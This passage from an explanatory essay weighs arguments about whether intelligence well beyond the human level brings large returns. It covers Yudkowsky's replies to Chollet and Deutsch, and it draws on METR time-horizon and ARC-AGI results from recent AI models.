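A more serious difficulty is that humans differ from chimpanzees in more than individual intelligence. There are far more of us, and language lets us build on what others have learned. If most of our success comes from having acquired this ability, a cleverer mind can't gain the same advantage by acquiring it again. Yudkowsky replies that the ability may be only weakly developed in us, because we still can't copy a skill from one brain to another as a computer copies a file. But he grants that first acquiring it may have brought most of the benefit. We can't settle this from the fossil record,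 because language and larger brains developed in the same lineage.

### Returns in recent AI models

Recent AI models give more direct evidence, though on narrower tasks. METR's time horizon was 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and a less certain 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work, these horizons imply a 23% chance of such a mistake per hour for the earlier model and 6% for the later one. Reducing that to 3% would double the horizon to about 23 hours, so a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks.

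GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the same increase in reasoning effort can raise a score a lot or hardly at all. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter, where the score was already 98%. The test had almost no room left for improvement there, so the small gain doesn't show that reasoning hardly matters.

Both results count against the view that returns on intelligence vanish just above the human level, at least for software and unfamiliar games. Neither shows how much more a better model would achieve outside the tests, because METR's tasks involve no waiting for customers or regulators and the puzzle games respond immediately.

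### Intelligence and its situation

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that a mind's intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain put into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea probably wouldn't survive long. Most of what people can do comes from their culture and tools, so a gifted person born 10,000 years ago couldn't have discovered quantum mechanics. On this view, improving a brain without improving its surroundings achieves little.

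Chollet also pointed to science, where researchers already use their results to improve their tools. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, but he judged that progress has been roughly linear, because each discovery is harder than the last and larger groups are harder to co-ordinate.

The best reply to the first argument is to compare different minds in the same situation. Yudkowsky thinks that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. If he is right, culture and individual intelligence multiply each other, so a better mind could get more from the same culture. AI models also learn from a large part of what people have written, so they don't start from nothing.

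The history of science shows what happens when a society adds more researchers with the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky notes that people have never been able to use the profits from agriculture, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. That history is therefore weak evidence about the returns on better researchers. It is stronger evidence about the returns on copies, since a million identical AI scientists might also struggle to co-ordinate and find new discoveries increasingly hard to make.

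### Whether humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason to doubt that machines could far surpass us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can use computers to add speed and memory to their own minds. If he is right, a person could in principle understand any idea that a superintelligence could.

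A similar idea appears in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where a "General Intelligence Theorem" implies that human-level minds can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky suspects this idea comes from the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. He imagines an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra but has an endless paper tape. By following simple rules, this person could simulate von Neumann's brain on the tape. The tape would then contain an understanding of linear algebra that the person still lacked. Gwern makes the same point with an ant that has billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks.

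Deutsch could answer that this misses his claim. People create new explanations and test them, which an ant following rules doesn't do, and he thinks that ability has no higher level. People do seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine. Yudkowsky replies that this is weak evidence that greater powers of abstraction wouldn't help, because people could hardly imagine in detail a technology they couldn't understand.

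Even if Deutsch is right, people and machines could differ enormously in what they achieve, because universality concerns what a mind can eventually understand, and optimisers usually have deadlines. If a machine can find and use an explanation in a day, and a person would need 10,000 years to work it out, the machine will use it first even though the person could eventually understand it.
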